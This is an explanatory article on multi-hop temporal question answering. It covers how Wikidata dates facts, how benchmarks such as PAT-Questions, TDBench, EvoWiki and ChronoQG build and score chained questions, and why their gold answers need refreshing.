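# Multi-hop temporal question answering: why chained questions about changing facts are harder than single lookups

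## Dated facts, chained questions and what a model remembers

Multi-hop temporal question answering means answering questions that link two or more facts, at least one of which changes over time. For example, to say who coaches a footballer today, one has to know which club the footballer plays for today and who coaches that club. People often ask search engines and chatbots such questions. Researchers also use them to test large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues, and which answer questions by making such predictions.

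A chained question about fixed facts, such as the birthplace of the author of *Hamlet*, has an answer that never changes. A question about a single changing fact, such as a club's current coach, takes one lookup. A chained question about changing facts is harder because every link must be correct for the date in question.

### Facts with dates attached

Many tests of this kind draw on a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities such as people, clubs and countries. The one most used here is Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Juventus". Without dates, this triple is hard to call true or false, since Ronaldo joined Juventus in 2018 and left in 2021.

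Wikidata's editors deal with this by attaching qualifiers to a triple, and a time qualifier is one that gives its start or end date. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, write the triple in round brackets and the qualifiers in square ones. In their notation, with the dates cut down to years, Ronaldo's time in Turin becomes:

(Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Juventus) [start time: 2018, end time: 2021]

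By Falquet and Aljalbout's count, about a fifth of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements had a qualifier at the start of 2025. Most of those qualifiers are unrelated to time. Those that limit when, where or for which part of a thing a statement holds make up less than a tenth of the total.

A missing date is hard to interpret because it can mean different things. Some facts have no date because they cannot change, like the location of the 1969 Woodstock festival. Others have held for as long as their subject has existed, like the number of floors in the Eiffel Tower. Still others hold only for now, like the thickness of the Aletsch Glacier, an example from Falquet and Aljalbout. If an editor has entered a start date but no end date, the fact is usually assumed to still hold. Ronaldo's present club, Al-Nassr of Riyadh, has a start time of 2023 and no end time, which is roughly how a knowledge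 graph expresses "currently".

### From one hop to two

"Which team does Ronaldo play for currently?" is a single-hop question. A hop is one step from an entity to another entity or value through one relation, and here a single triple supplies the answer. The question is also present-anchored, because its answer depends on when someone asks it. Words like "currently" and "previous" typically signal such questions. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of present-anchored questions, adds a second relation to this one: "Who is the head coach of the team that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for currently?" This is a multi-hop question, in which the answer to one hop is needed to ask the next.

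In symbols close to those of Meem and colleagues, with a question mark for the unknown, the short question is

(Ronaldo, member of sports team, ?, now)

and the long one puts the whole of it in the place of a subject:

((Ronaldo, member of sports team, ?, now), head coach, ?, now)

The inner question mark stands for the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops. Here it is Al-Nassr, which does not appear in the question, so the person or program answering has to supply it. A model working from memory finds nothing in the wording that points directly to facts about Al-Nassr, and a search engine that receives the question as typed has no club name to match.

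The gold answer is the answer a benchmark counts as correct at a stated date, and an example about a footballer particularly needs one. Here the date is the end of December 2023, and "team" means Ronaldo's club, since he was also playing for Portugal. The first hop links Ronaldo to Al-Nassr. DW's *Saudi football club Al Nassr signs Cristiano Ronaldo* (2022) says his contract runs to June 2025, and Arab News' *Al-Nassr and Ronaldo end 2023 on a high* (2023) describes a goal he scored for the club on 30 December 2023. The second hop links Al-Nassr to its coach. The Associated Press (2023) reported on 6 July 2023 that the club had hired Luís Castro, who kept the job until 17 September 2024, so he is the gold answer for December 2023.

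The answer changed when Stefano Pioli took over the day after Castro's dismissal, and by late 2026 the coach was Ange Postecoglou. Ronaldo was still at Al-Nassr, so the answer to the short question stayed the same for three years while the answer to the long one changed more than once. A benchmark that still marked "Luís Castro" as correct would have penalised up-to-date models.

Dates also restrict which triples can be combined. Falquet and Aljalbout state the general rule that two dated facts support a conclusion only if their periods overlap, and that the conclusion holds only during the overlap. If Ronaldo belongs to a club during T₁ and a person coaches that club during T₂, that person coaches Ronaldo during T₁ ∩ T₂. For Al-Nassr and Castro, the overlap runs from July 2023 to September 2024, which includes December 2023. Ronaldo's first spell at Manchester United, by contrast, lasted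 from 2003 to 2009, and Erik ten Hag became the club's manager in 2022. Both triples are correct, but a program that joined them without checking the dates would conclude that Ten Hag coached the young Ronaldo. Ten Hag coached him only during his second spell at the club, which ended in November 2022.

### How a model answers, and how testers mark it

A language model has no such table of triples. Its parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without looking anything up. Nobody can simply read facts off those numbers, so testers ask the model questions. Here, a model "knows" Ronaldo's club if it gives the right club when asked.

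The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Meem and colleagues list January 2022 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and September 2022 for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. Ronaldo signed for Al-Nassr on 30 December 2022, after both cutoffs. But the cutoff is only an upper limit on how recent a model's facts can be. When the researchers asked for Ronaldo's current team, Llama-2-7B gave an outdated answer, Juventus, which he had left about a year before the model's data ended. A plausible reason is that the training data still contained articles from his three years at Juventus alongside newer ones.

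In closed-book answering, the model receives only the question and must rely on its parametric knowledge. Its accuracy on a present-anchored question therefore depends partly on how recently it was trained. Meem and colleagues tried to allow for this by also telling the open models to assume it was December 2021 and marking their replies against the answers for that month.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, before the model answers. In Meem and colleagues' version, Google's search service returned up to five Wikipedia pages for each question. A program split these into chunks of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), ranked the chunks by how well their wording matched the question, and gave the model the best five. RAG can supply facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff if the right passage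 is among those five.

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In the running example, the model might write that Ronaldo plays for Al-Nassr and that Luís Castro coaches Al-Nassr, then answer "Castro". Writing down the bridge entity makes it available for the next hop and lets a reader check it. A model that answers immediately has to combine the two facts inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning.

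Testers usually mark replies by exact match (EM), which counts an answer as correct when its text matches the gold answer or a listed alias. Aliases allow "Man United" to be accepted when the gold answer is "Manchester United F.C." For most of their models, Meem and colleagues use a looser form, which accepts a reply if it contains the gold answer or the gold answer contains it. EM checks only the final answer. One question from Meem and colleagues asks for the chief executive of Ken Murphy's current employer. The employer is the supermarket chain Tesco, and its chief executive is Ken Murphy. Two models replied "Ken Murphy" without any documents and were marked correct. They may have identified Tesco first, or they may have repeated the only name in the question.

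### Four causes of a wrong answer

If a model gets the December 2023 question wrong, the simplest explanation is that one of the two facts is missing from its parametric knowledge, and reasoning cannot make up for that. The model may then decline to answer or fill the gap with a related name. Falcon-7B, another small open model in Meem and colleagues' test, placed Ronaldo at Manchester United and named the coach as Zlatan Ibrahimović, who had played for the club but never coached it.

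The model may instead have both facts but fail to combine them. It answers Al-Nassr when asked for Ronaldo's club and Castro when asked who coaches Al-Nassr, but names someone other than Castro when asked the chained question. More training text about Saudi football would do little to help, because the model doesn't use the answer to one hop as the starting point of the next.

A model can join the hops correctly and still give a wrong answer because one of its facts is outdated. GPT-3.5 answered that Ronaldo played for Manchester United under Ole Gunnar Solskjær, which was true in the autumn of 2021. Such errors are easier to recognise than inventions because the answer was once correct and the knowledge graph still lists it with its dates. Meem and colleagues used this to sort their models' mistakes. They compared each wrong reply with the earlier objects of the same triple and their aliases,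 used keywords to pick out replies such as "unknown", and treated the rest as false or incomplete.

The remaining cause, evidence not found or misread, arises when a model works from documents. The search may return nothing useful about one of the hops. When GPT-3.5 was given documents and asked who coached the team of José Sosa, an Argentine footballer, it answered that the documents did not mention the coach. The model may also misread useful evidence. Falcon-7B, also given documents, named Joko Widodo as the spouse of Indonesia's head of state. Widodo was the head of state, and his wife is called Iriana, so the model had found the bridge entity but gave it as the final answer.

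The causes can occur together, and a wrong answer often fits more than one of them. Llama-2-7B answered "Juventus" both when asked for Ronaldo's team and when asked for the team's coach. The first answer was outdated. The model may have given the second because it stopped after the first hop or because it didn't know who coached Juventus. To find out which, a tester has to ask the same model about each hop separately, for the same date, and compare those answers with the chained one.

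## Kinds of chained temporal question and how each is generated

A tester can ask about each hop separately only if it is clear what the hops are, which depends on how the question was built. Most researchers use programs to write chained temporal questions, since a useful test needs hundreds or thousands of them. These programs pick dated facts from a database, join them and put the result into words. The program's design determines which facts a question links and which date applies to each.

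Questions generated by different programs can look alike but work differently. In the question about who coaches Ronaldo's current team, both hops refer to today. In a question about who led a country when it hosted the Olympics, the first hop also supplies the date for the second. In other questions, the hard part is working out a period of time, and there may be only one relation. Researchers have called all of these "multi-hop".

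### Relation chains anchored to the present

The Ronaldo question comes from PAT-Questions, a set of 6,172 questions that Meem and colleagues generated from Wikidata. They started from TempReason, a 2023 dataset by Qingyu Tan, Hwee Tou Ng and Lidong Bing. Its questions come from templates, which are sentences with gaps for names and dates, and Meem and colleagues reused two templates for each relation. For "member of sports team", the completed questions might read "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2021?" and "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for before Real Madrid F.C.?"

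Their program first rewrites the templates to refer to the present. It replaces the year with "currently" and the named team with "the current team", which gives "Which team does Ronaldo play for currently?" and "Which team did Ronaldo play for before the current team?" In the symbolic form, only the time slot changes, from 2021 to "now" or, in the "before" question, to the period just before Ronaldo joined his current team. The program does this for nine relations: sports team, position held, employer, political party, head coach, chairperson, head of government, head of state and owner.

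Next, the program fills in the subjects. TempReason stores each subject's Wikidata identifier, so the program doesn't have to guess which one a question is about when several share a name. The program then looks up the answers for December 2021 and December 2023, which completes the single-hop questions.

To add a second hop, Meem and colleagues needed relations that start from the answers to the first. They took a random sample of single-hop questions that included every template, collected all the facts Wikidata holds about the answers, and kept the relations that these answers have in common. Football clubs, for instance, tend to have a head coach, a home venue, an owner and a headquarters. They preferred to build on the answers because these are more varied than the subjects, including teams, employers and heads of government, and so offer more relations to choose from.

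The program then inserts one of these relations into a single-hop template. "Which team does {s} play for currently?", where {s} stands for the subject, becomes "What is the home venue of the team that {s} plays for currently?" Some of the twelve second relations, such as birthplace, never change. In "Where was the current head coach of {s} born?", only the first hop changes over time, so the answer can change only when the team changes its coach.

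Finally, the program fills in the subjects again, looks up the new answers and drops any question for which Wikidata lacks a fact, such as a spouse or a founder. The entry for each remaining question stores the bridge entity with the answer, so a tester can split the chain into single lookups using the entry alone. For example, the entry for the question about the spouse of Indonesia's head of state has Indonesia as the subject, the two relations, Widodo as the bridge entity and Iriana as the answer.

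The result is 2,882 single-hop and 3,290 multi-hop questions, none with more than two hops. Both groups split almost evenly between "current" and "before the current" questions, with 1,442 and 1,440 respectively for single-hop, and 1,617 and 1,673 for multi-hop.

### The query behind a question

Each question comes with a query that retrieves its answer, so Meem and colleagues can refresh the answers without writing new questions. The query is in SPARQL, the standard language for querying knowledge graphs like Wikidata. According to *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, most queries contain a set of triple patterns, which are triples where a variable may replace the subject, relation or object. Variables begin with a question mark. The SELECT line names the variables whose values the query returns, the WHERE part holds the patterns, and a FILTER removes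 matches that fail a condition. A variable that occurs in two patterns must have the same value in both, which connects one hop to the next.

Dates make a Wikidata query longer, because a plain triple links an item directly to a value and leaves no place to attach a date. Every item in Wikidata has a number starting with Q and every relation has one starting with P. For example, Ronaldo is Q11571, "member of sports team" is P54 and "head coach" is P286. *Statements with Qualifiers*, a tutorial for Wikidata's query service, describes a second route from item to value, which passes through a statement node, a point in the graph that stands for the statement itself. The prefix "p:" leads from the item to this node, "ps:" from the node to the value, and "pq:" from the node to a qualifier. The tutorial uses the release dates of the nine *Star Wars* films as an example. A simple query returns 32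 dates because films open on different days in different countries, and only the qualifier shows which country each date belongs to.

Meem and colleagues publish their patterns one hop at a time. Two of them joined together, without the lines that fetch readable names, give a query for Ronaldo's coach:

```
SELECT ?coach WHERE {
  wd:Q11571 p:P54 ?spell .
  ?spell ps:P54 ?team .
  ?spell pq:P580 ?joined .
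  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?spell pq:P582 ?left . }

  ?team p:P286 ?job .
  ?job ps:P286 ?coach .
  ?job pq:P580 ?appointed .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?job pq:P582 ?departed . }
}
ORDER BY DESC(?joined)
```

The first block finds a team where Ronaldo's spell has a start time (P580) but no end time (P582). The second block finds a coach of that team whose spell also has a start time but no end time. The variable ?team occurs in both blocks, and its value is the bridge entity. The last line puts the team Ronaldo joined most recently first, which matters because he has also played for Portugal since 2003, so the query matches Portugal's coach as well.

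Some questions don't fit this pattern. An end time may be in the future, as when an official's term has a set end date, so a companion query accepts end times later than today. For "previous" questions, the query keeps only the periods that have ended, and the program picks the latest. A fixed relation such as birthplace has no start time, so when the second relation is fixed, the query must leave out the lines about dates or it will find nothing.

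For most multi-hop questions, Meem and colleagues' program starts the second block from the stored bridge entity instead of running the two blocks together. Refreshing the answers therefore requires rerunning the first block as well. Otherwise, the query will keep returning Al-Nassr's coach after Ronaldo has left the club.

### Questions with an implied date

Suppose someone asks who was president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics. The bridge entity is South Korea, but South Korea has had many presidents, so you also need the date of the Games. The year alone is not enough, because Roh Tae-woo succeeded Chun Doo-hwan in February 1988. The Games opened in September, so the answer is Roh.

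This question comes from TDBench, a benchmark that Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. Their temporal databases are tables in which every row has a start and an end date. One table lists Olympic Games with their host countries and dates, and another lists national leaders with their country, role and term of office. A join combines rows from two tables that agree on a shared column, here the country. A temporal join also requires the periods of the two rows to overlap, the same rule that prevents a program from making Erik ten Hag the coach of the young Ronaldo. Here, the temporal join drops Chun's row and keeps Roh's.

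The program also has to work out which columns belong in the question and which column holds the answer. Kim and colleagues get this from rules that database designers often write down anyway, to catch contradictory entries. A temporal functional dependency is a rule that certain columns fix the value of another column at any given moment. A country and a role fix a name, because a country has only one president at a time, although the name changes over the years. An Olympic edition, for its part, fixes a host country. One rule can then feed into the other:

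edition → country

country, role → name (at any one time)

so: edition, role → name (at any one time)

The last line omits the country. The program puts the text to the left of the arrow into the question and makes the text to the right the answer, so the host country becomes a bridge entity that the question never names. The question includes the role because many host countries have had both a president and a prime minister, or a monarch and a prime minister.

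Kim and colleagues generate TDBench's questions without templates. Their program writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying tables, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turns it into three differently worded questions. These questions vary more than templated ones, but some contain mistakes. When the researchers compared 130 questions with their queries, 91.5% matched. In the most common mismatch, GPT-4o changed "prime minister of Japan" to "Japanese prime minister", which assumes a nationality that the table doesn't record. In other cases, it shortened "1 November" to "November".

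The name "1988 Summer Olympics" includes the year. Kim and colleagues also generate a harder form that identifies the Games by number instead, as in "Who was the president of the host country for the 7th Winter Olympic Games?" Answering this requires finding that these were the 1956 Games, that Cortina d'Ampezzo in Italy hosted them, and that Giovanni Gronchi was Italy's president at the time. The researchers count three hops in this form and two in the form with the year. The extra hop exists only for a person or model answering from memory or documents, because the database has the number, year and host country in the same row of its Olympics table.

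TDBench has 396 multi-hop questions, all about Olympic hosts and their leaders. Their answers can't go out of date, unlike the answer to the Ronaldo question, because the questions are about past Games.

### Steps in time

Answering the Olympic question requires carrying both a bridge entity and a date from one hop to the next, but some questions require carrying only a date. *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) introduces Complex-TR, a dataset built around such questions as a successor to the same team's TempReason. The paper defines a hop as a temporal expression, either a point in time or a length of time, and a multi-hop question as one that contains several.

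Tan and colleagues take an example from Elon Musk's Wikipedia biography. According to the article, Musk was born in 1971, moved to Canada at 18 and enrolled at a university there two years later. The passage doesn't give the year he enrolled, so a reader has to add 1971 + 18 + 2 to get 1991. They call this a three-hop expression, although the reader doesn't move from one entity to another to work it out.

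Complex-TR is built from Wikidata triples that had time qualifiers in March 2023, grouped by subject. It uses 2,000 of these groups, with about nine dated facts in each. A group may contain different relations, such as a football club's owners and its coaches, so a question can use one fact to date another. Some templates give a period, as in "Who were the chairs of FC Barcelona from March 1984 to March 2003?", which has two answers, Josep Lluís Núñez and Enric Reyna. Others give a date and a distance from it. "Where was Lynne Bowker educated 15 years before June 2005?" refers to June 1990, and the answer is the University of Ottawa.

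In the remaining questions, another event sets the time, and the number of hops can depend on a single word. "What team did Kobe Bryant play for before the LA Lakers?" has one hop by Tan and colleagues' count, because only the date he joined the Lakers matters. "What awards did Kobe Bryant win when he was playing for the LA Lakers?" is multi-hop, because the date he left matters as well. Of the dataset's 10,833 questions, 6,985 are multi-hop in this sense, and the rest are one-hop questions for comparison.

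Tan and colleagues point out that their hops differ from those in a knowledge graph, where researchers count the triples that an answer requires. If one counts both the relations to follow and the temporal expressions in the same few questions, the two numbers have little to do with each other:

| Question | Relations to follow | Temporal expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Which team does Ronaldo play for currently? | 1 | 1 |
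| Who is the head coach of the team that Ronaldo plays for currently? | 2 | 1 |
| Who were the chairs of FC Barcelona from March 1984 to March 2003? | 1 | 2 |
| Where was Lynne Bowker educated 15 years before June 2005? | 1 | 2 |

A score on "multi-hop temporal questions" can therefore refer to different abilities. The coach question tests whether a model can get from Ronaldo to Al-Nassr and from there to its coach, while the question about Bowker mostly tests whether it can subtract. TDBench has similar questions outside its multi-hop set, such as one asking for the president of Brazil whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019 (Michel Temer). Kim and colleagues don't count this as multi-hop because it uses only one table, but it would be by Tan and colleagues' definition, since it combines a date with a length of time.

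A few questions are multi-hop either way. "Who were the owners of Chelsea F.C. when Thomas Tuchel was the head coach?" requires two relations, because finding the owners first requires finding Tuchel's dates. The club changed hands during his time, so the answer is Roman Abramovich and Todd Boehly. The question already names the club, so the first lookup only has to find a pair of dates, not a bridge entity.

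Tan and colleagues also mention a use of the term for questions that a reader can answer only by combining several paragraphs. Whether a question counts depends as much on the documents as on the question itself. For example, one paragraph is enough if it names both Ronaldo's club and the club's coach, as a match report might.

### Counting relations and dates separately

One way to avoid this confusion is to count hops and time constraints separately for each question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *ChronoQG* for a dataset they released in July 2026. They built it to test programs that write questions from a knowledge graph, but their procedure also addresses a weakness of question-answering tests.

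Many generators choose a set of facts first and add a time phrase afterwards, so the phrase may make no difference to the answer. For example, "currently" adds nothing to a question about a politician's party if the politician has only ever belonged to one. Liu and colleagues' program instead narrows a list of candidates until one is left. It begins with an entity and a relation that 5 to 50 candidates share. In their worked example, 26 people in the knowledge graph studied at the University of Calgary. The program then chooses a shape for the question, which can be a single hop, a chain of two or three hops, or a branch in which two relations lead from the same person.

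In this example, the program creates a branch by adding the condition that the person also studied at the University of Alberta, which leaves 4 of the 26 candidates. It then adds a time constraint, that the person's years at Calgary began before their years at Alberta and overlapped with them, which leaves only Vikram Sabhaney. The question's record lists two hops and one time constraint. For a chain, the program would have followed another relation from each candidate and continued from the entities it reached, much as PAT-Questions goes from clubs to coaches.

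Each step must change the list of candidates, so no question can include a time phrase that leaves the list unchanged. The program also removes any constraint that another one already covers, such as "after 2000" in a question that contains "between 2005 and 2010".

The constraints come from a list of 26 ways two dated facts can relate. Thirteen are the relations between two periods that the computer scientist James Allen set out in 1983, such as one period overlapping another or ending exactly when another begins. Kim and colleagues use the same thirteen for the single-table questions in TDBench. The other thirteen involve facts with only one date, such as a birth. Liu and colleagues add three kinds of ranking, by start, end and duration, for questions about the earliest or the third-longest of something. In the parts of the dataset where questions have several time constraints, questions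 average about 1.5 hops and 2.3 to 2.6 constraints, so much of their difficulty probably comes from the dates.

The raw questions are long and stiff, so GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rewrites them. As with TDBench, rewriting can change the meaning. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about who played for the team Alex Ferguson coached, where the player's time at the club had to overlap with Ferguson's in a particular way. The rewritten version, "Who played for Alex Ferguson's team between 1996 and 2013?", lost the overlap condition. To catch such errors, another model, GPT-5-mini, answers each rewritten question from the supporting facts alone. If it doesn't reach the intended answer, the question gets one repair, and the program discards it if that fails too. A last filter looks for questions that contain their own answer, and would have caught the one in PAT-Questions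 about Ken Murphy's employer. After these checks, 16,011 questions remained.

Under Liu and colleagues' hop count, a two-hop question doesn't necessarily have a bridge entity. The Calgary example is more a question with two conditions than a chain. It names both universities, so one could look up the two lists of students in either order and compare them, without needing the answer to one hop to ask about the other.

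### Hard cases

Even the simplest "before" question is hard to classify under the definitions. PAT-Questions classifies "Which team did Ronaldo play for before the current team?" as single-hop because it uses one relation and a single triple holds the answer. But identifying that triple requires first finding the current team, or at least the date he joined it.

With a second relation on top, the dates themselves become ambiguous. Ronaldo's last club before Al-Nassr was Manchester United. "The head coach of the team that he played for before the current team" could be the club's coach today or the coach when he played there. Meem and colleagues take today's coach. In their notation, slightly simplified, the question is

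((Ronaldo, member of sports team, ?, before the current team), head coach, ?, now)

and they apply the same rule to all their multi-hop questions: the final answer has to be right for the moment when someone asks. The wording is on their side, since the template begins with "Who is". Still, a person who gave the name of Ronaldo's old coach would have understood the question in a reasonable way, and would get no marks for it.

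In December 2023 both readings had the same answer, because Ten Hag had been in charge when Ronaldo left and was still there. After the club replaced him in late 2024, the answers differed. The historical reading is also ambiguous. Ole Gunnar Solskjær, Ralf Rangnick and Ten Hag all managed the team during Ronaldo's second spell, so "the coach at that time" has at least three answers unless the question fixes a date, such as the day Ronaldo left.

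A temporal join would give the opposite result. If Kim and colleagues' program joined a table of players to a table of coaches, it would keep only the coaches whose time at the club overlapped with Ronaldo's. Solskjær would be a correct answer, and a coach who arrived in 2024 would not. The same question could therefore appear in two benchmarks with conflicting gold answers. Question writers can avoid this by specifying a time for each hop, as in "Who now coaches the club that Ronaldo left in 2022?" This ambiguity about dates doesn't arise when the second relation is fixed, as in "Where was the previous head coach of {s} born?"

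Another template in PAT-Questions is "Who was the last person to hold the position that {s} held previously?" It uses the relation "replaces", so the gold answer is the predecessor of {s}. From the wording alone, "the last person to hold the position" could equally mean the most recent holder, who may be a successor. The number of hops is debatable here too. The query needs only one statement, because the predecessor is in a qualifier on the statement that gives the position, but a model working from memory needs two steps to name the position and then the person who held it before {s}.

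Ordinal numbers raise a similar difficulty. "The 17th US president" may be a hop or just another name for Andrew Johnson. Answering "Who was the wife of the 17th US president?" seems to take two hops, first to Andrew Johnson and then to Eliza Johnson. Kim and colleagues count this way, giving "24th Summer Olympics" one hop more than "1988 Summer Olympics". In ChronoQG, ranking by start date is a time constraint, so the number 17 would add to the count of constraints but not to the count of hops. In a program like Meem and colleagues', which fills templates with Wikidata items, "the 17th US president" could only be a label for an item, so it would count as neither a hop nor a constraint.

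Whether an ordinal such as "the 17th president" adds a hop for a language model probably depends on how often the phrase occurs in its training text. Many pages introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th president, so a model may well get from the phrase to his wife without an intermediate step. Hardly anyone refers to the 17th chair of FC Barcelona, so a model would have to put the chairs in order and count. Counting can also go wrong. Grover Cleveland was both the 22nd and the 24th US president, and a program that ranks people instead of terms of office is off by one from then on. It seems best to count an ordinal as a hop whenever it stands in for an entity from which the next relation starts, even though a model may resolve a well-known one without extra work. Unlike "the current president", an ordinal has a fixed answer.

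## Checking the answers and keeping them current

A question about "the current coach" can stay in use for years while its answer changes, so benchmark maintainers have to check each gold answer at the start and again whenever the facts change. Chained questions need more checking than single lookups because a mistake in the first hop doesn't show in the final answer. For example, "Luís Castro" is a plausible answer to a question about who coaches Ronaldo's team, whether or not Ronaldo still plays for the team Castro coaches.

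### What a correct chained answer requires

Each triple has to be true at the date the question sets for it. Exact-match scoring doesn't check dates, so a model can get credit for the right name even when it has the wrong dates. To find such cases, Kim and colleagues asked eight models about current facts and when each fact began. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, requiring a correct start date as well as a correct answer lowered scores by 21.7% on average. Under this requirement, a model that named Castro but dated his appointment to 2021 would be marked wrong, although exact match would accept its answer.

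Each hop before the last also has to lead to a single entity. Otherwise "Ronaldo's team" could mean his club or Portugal, which have different coaches. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark with questions of up to three hops. It allows several objects only in the last hop, where any of them counts as a correct answer. WikiBigEdit, the benchmark in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025), is stricter and leaves out every combination of subject and relation that has more than one object. This removes more ambiguity, but it also rules out any question about the employer of someone with two jobs.

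The question's wording must not reveal the bridge entity. One of Tang and colleagues' examples starts from the Russian runner Ksenija Zadorina and asks which state her country of citizenship succeeded. The bridge entity is Russia and the answer is the Soviet Union. If the question said "Russia", only one hop would be left. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the templated questions into natural English and is told to mention only the first subject and the relations. Even so, a reader can guess Russia from Zadorina's name without knowing anything about her, and checking the wording can't prevent that.

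Finally, the marking has to accept aliases, which Meem and colleagues collect from Wikidata and store with each question. Their looser form of exact match can be too lenient. It would accept "Manchester" for "Manchester United F.C.", and it would also accept a reply that named both Castro and his successor, since the reply contains the right name.

### Running the query again

The stored queries in PAT-Questions keep working because a question's subject and relation stay fixed and only the object changes. Most of the facts tend to change at most once every six months, so the answers don't need frequent refreshing.

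When they built the dataset, Meem and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers by hand, about a sixth of the total. Refreshing the dataset replaces answers without repeating this check, so errors that enter Wikidata later also enter the benchmark.

Refreshing a benchmark can also shrink it, because a question may no longer have an answer. One example is the question about the spouse of Indonesia's head of state. Prabowo Subianto succeeded Joko Widodo in October 2024. Rerunning only the second hop, from Widodo, still returns Iriana, who is his wife but no longer the spouse of the head of state. Rerunning both hops leads to Prabowo, who divorced in 1998 and had no wife when he took office. The benchmark's maintainers then have to withdraw the question until it has an answer again.

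Meem and colleagues promised to refresh the answers every quarter with a scheduled program. In January 2026, about two years later, their project page still listed only the original answers for December 2021 and December 2023. The data are in a separate GitHub repository, so the page alone doesn't prove that the updates stopped. Anyone can also run the queries, but two groups that do so on different days may get different gold answers. To compare their results, they'd have to publish the refresh date with their scores.

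The method also depends on Wikidata being up to date. Meem and colleagues warn that delays there can leave some gold answers outdated. If a club dismisses its coach on Monday and an editor records this on Friday, a refresh on Wednesday will still return the old coach, and a model with access to current news will be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Comparing snapshots

A query returns today's answer, but it doesn't show whether that answer changed recently. Researchers need to know which answers have changed to test whether models still give outdated answers. They can find out by comparing stored copies of the knowledge graph from different dates.

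Tang and colleagues use copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. The first date is early enough for most models to have seen the facts of the time, the second stands for a model's knowledge cutoff, and the third is the date of the test. Their program matches facts across the three copies by their Wikidata identifiers and sorts them into three categories. It keeps a fact only if Wikipedia's text supports it at the right dates:

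| Category | Wikidata | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Same value in all three copies | Mentions the fact in all three copies |
| Evolved | Present in September 2021, different later | Mentions the new value only from the time of the change |
| Uncharted | Absent before May 2024 | Mentions the fact only in May 2024 |

In the Wikipedia check, a fact about a person passes if the object's name occurs on the person's page, or the person's name on the object's page. This filters out many of Wikidata's stray entries and gives the tester a passage to use as evidence. But a name can appear for other reasons. For example, a footballer's page may name a club only because the player once scored against it.

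The benchmark's instructions for human raters illustrate the comparison with a question about the occupation of Ashley Neal, an Englishman born in December 1974. An earlier copy of Wikidata lists "association football player", and the newest answer is "driving instructor" and "YouTuber". Because an existing value changed, the program classifies the fact as evolved. It then looks for the new occupations in Wikipedia and finds the sentence "Retired from football, Neal now works as a driving instructor and YouTuber." The program would reject the fact if the older version of the page also mentioned those occupations.

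The finished entry stores the two new occupations as the latest answer, along with a longer list that includes the old one, so a tester can tell an outdated reply ("footballer") from an invented one ("dentist"). To turn this into a chain, the program could start from Neal's father, the former Liverpool defender Phil Neal, and ask for his son's occupation. The first hop would use a stable fact and the second an evolved one.

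The example also has a weakness, because the change between the snapshots was an edit to Neal's entry and not a change of career. He was 46 at the first snapshot and had almost certainly stopped playing professional football long before. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that newly added entries may contain old knowledge. A model that calls Neal a footballer is giving an outdated answer, but not necessarily because its training ended too early.

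The category "evolved" also covers facts that changed before the model's cutoff. Ronaldo's club counts as evolved because he was at Manchester United in September 2021 and at Al-Nassr in May 2024. He moved a full year before January 2024, so the training data of a model with that cutoff could well include the move. "Uncharted" is the only category in which every fact was added to Wikidata after the cutoff, and some of those facts may describe older events.

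EvoWiki has 3,819 questions about stable facts, 3,491 about evolved ones and 2,954 about uncharted ones. To check their quality, four computational linguists rated 180 questions, 20 for each number of hops in each category. They scored each question from one to three on fluency, how clearly it could be answered, and the accuracy of its gold answer. Accuracy scores averaged 93.2% for stable facts, 94.6% for evolved ones and 91.0% for uncharted ones.

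Even a wrong answer earned one point out of three, so these percentages are not shares of correct answers. The figures are consistent with all four raters marking every question and the researchers dividing the total points by the maximum. If so, the uncharted answers lost 65 of 720 possible points. A rating below full accuracy loses one or two points, so between 33 and 65 of the 240 ratings, or about 14% to 27%, were below full accuracy. The raters attributed most of the inaccuracies to noise in Wikidata.

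Tang and colleagues also found that some of their three-hop questions may need only two hops. For example, a chain could lead from Ronaldo to his club, Al-Nassr, then to Riyadh, where the club has its headquarters, and then to Saudi Arabia. Anyone who knows that Al-Nassr is a Saudi club can skip Riyadh. The program can't reliably detect such shortcuts, so the researchers report two-hop and three-hop questions together in their main results. Those multi-hop scores therefore can't show how much harder a third hop is.

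### Linking the facts that changed

Thede and colleagues wanted a steady supply of new facts for testing knowledge editing, which means changing a stored fact in a model without fully retraining it. Their program downloads each new copy of Wikidata, compares it with the previous one, and picks out the triples that are new or have changed. Language models then turn these triples into questions.

The first version contains 506,035 question-answer pairs covering eight intervals between 1 February and 1 July 2024. The intervals range from about ten days to a month. The number of pairs ranges from 26,790 for the first 19 days of February to 121,754 for April. Before writing questions, the program removes circular facts, names in non-Roman scripts, single-character names and phrases longer than five words. A final filter checks that each question contains its subject and relation and doesn't reveal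 the answer.

To create chains, the program looks for two changed triples where the object of one is the subject of the other. For example:

(podcast, named after, iPod)

(iPod, manufacturer, Apple)

The question leaves out the iPod by asking which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. Only about 3.9% of the changed triples could be linked this way, which is unsurprising, since both facts have to appear among the changes of the same interval.

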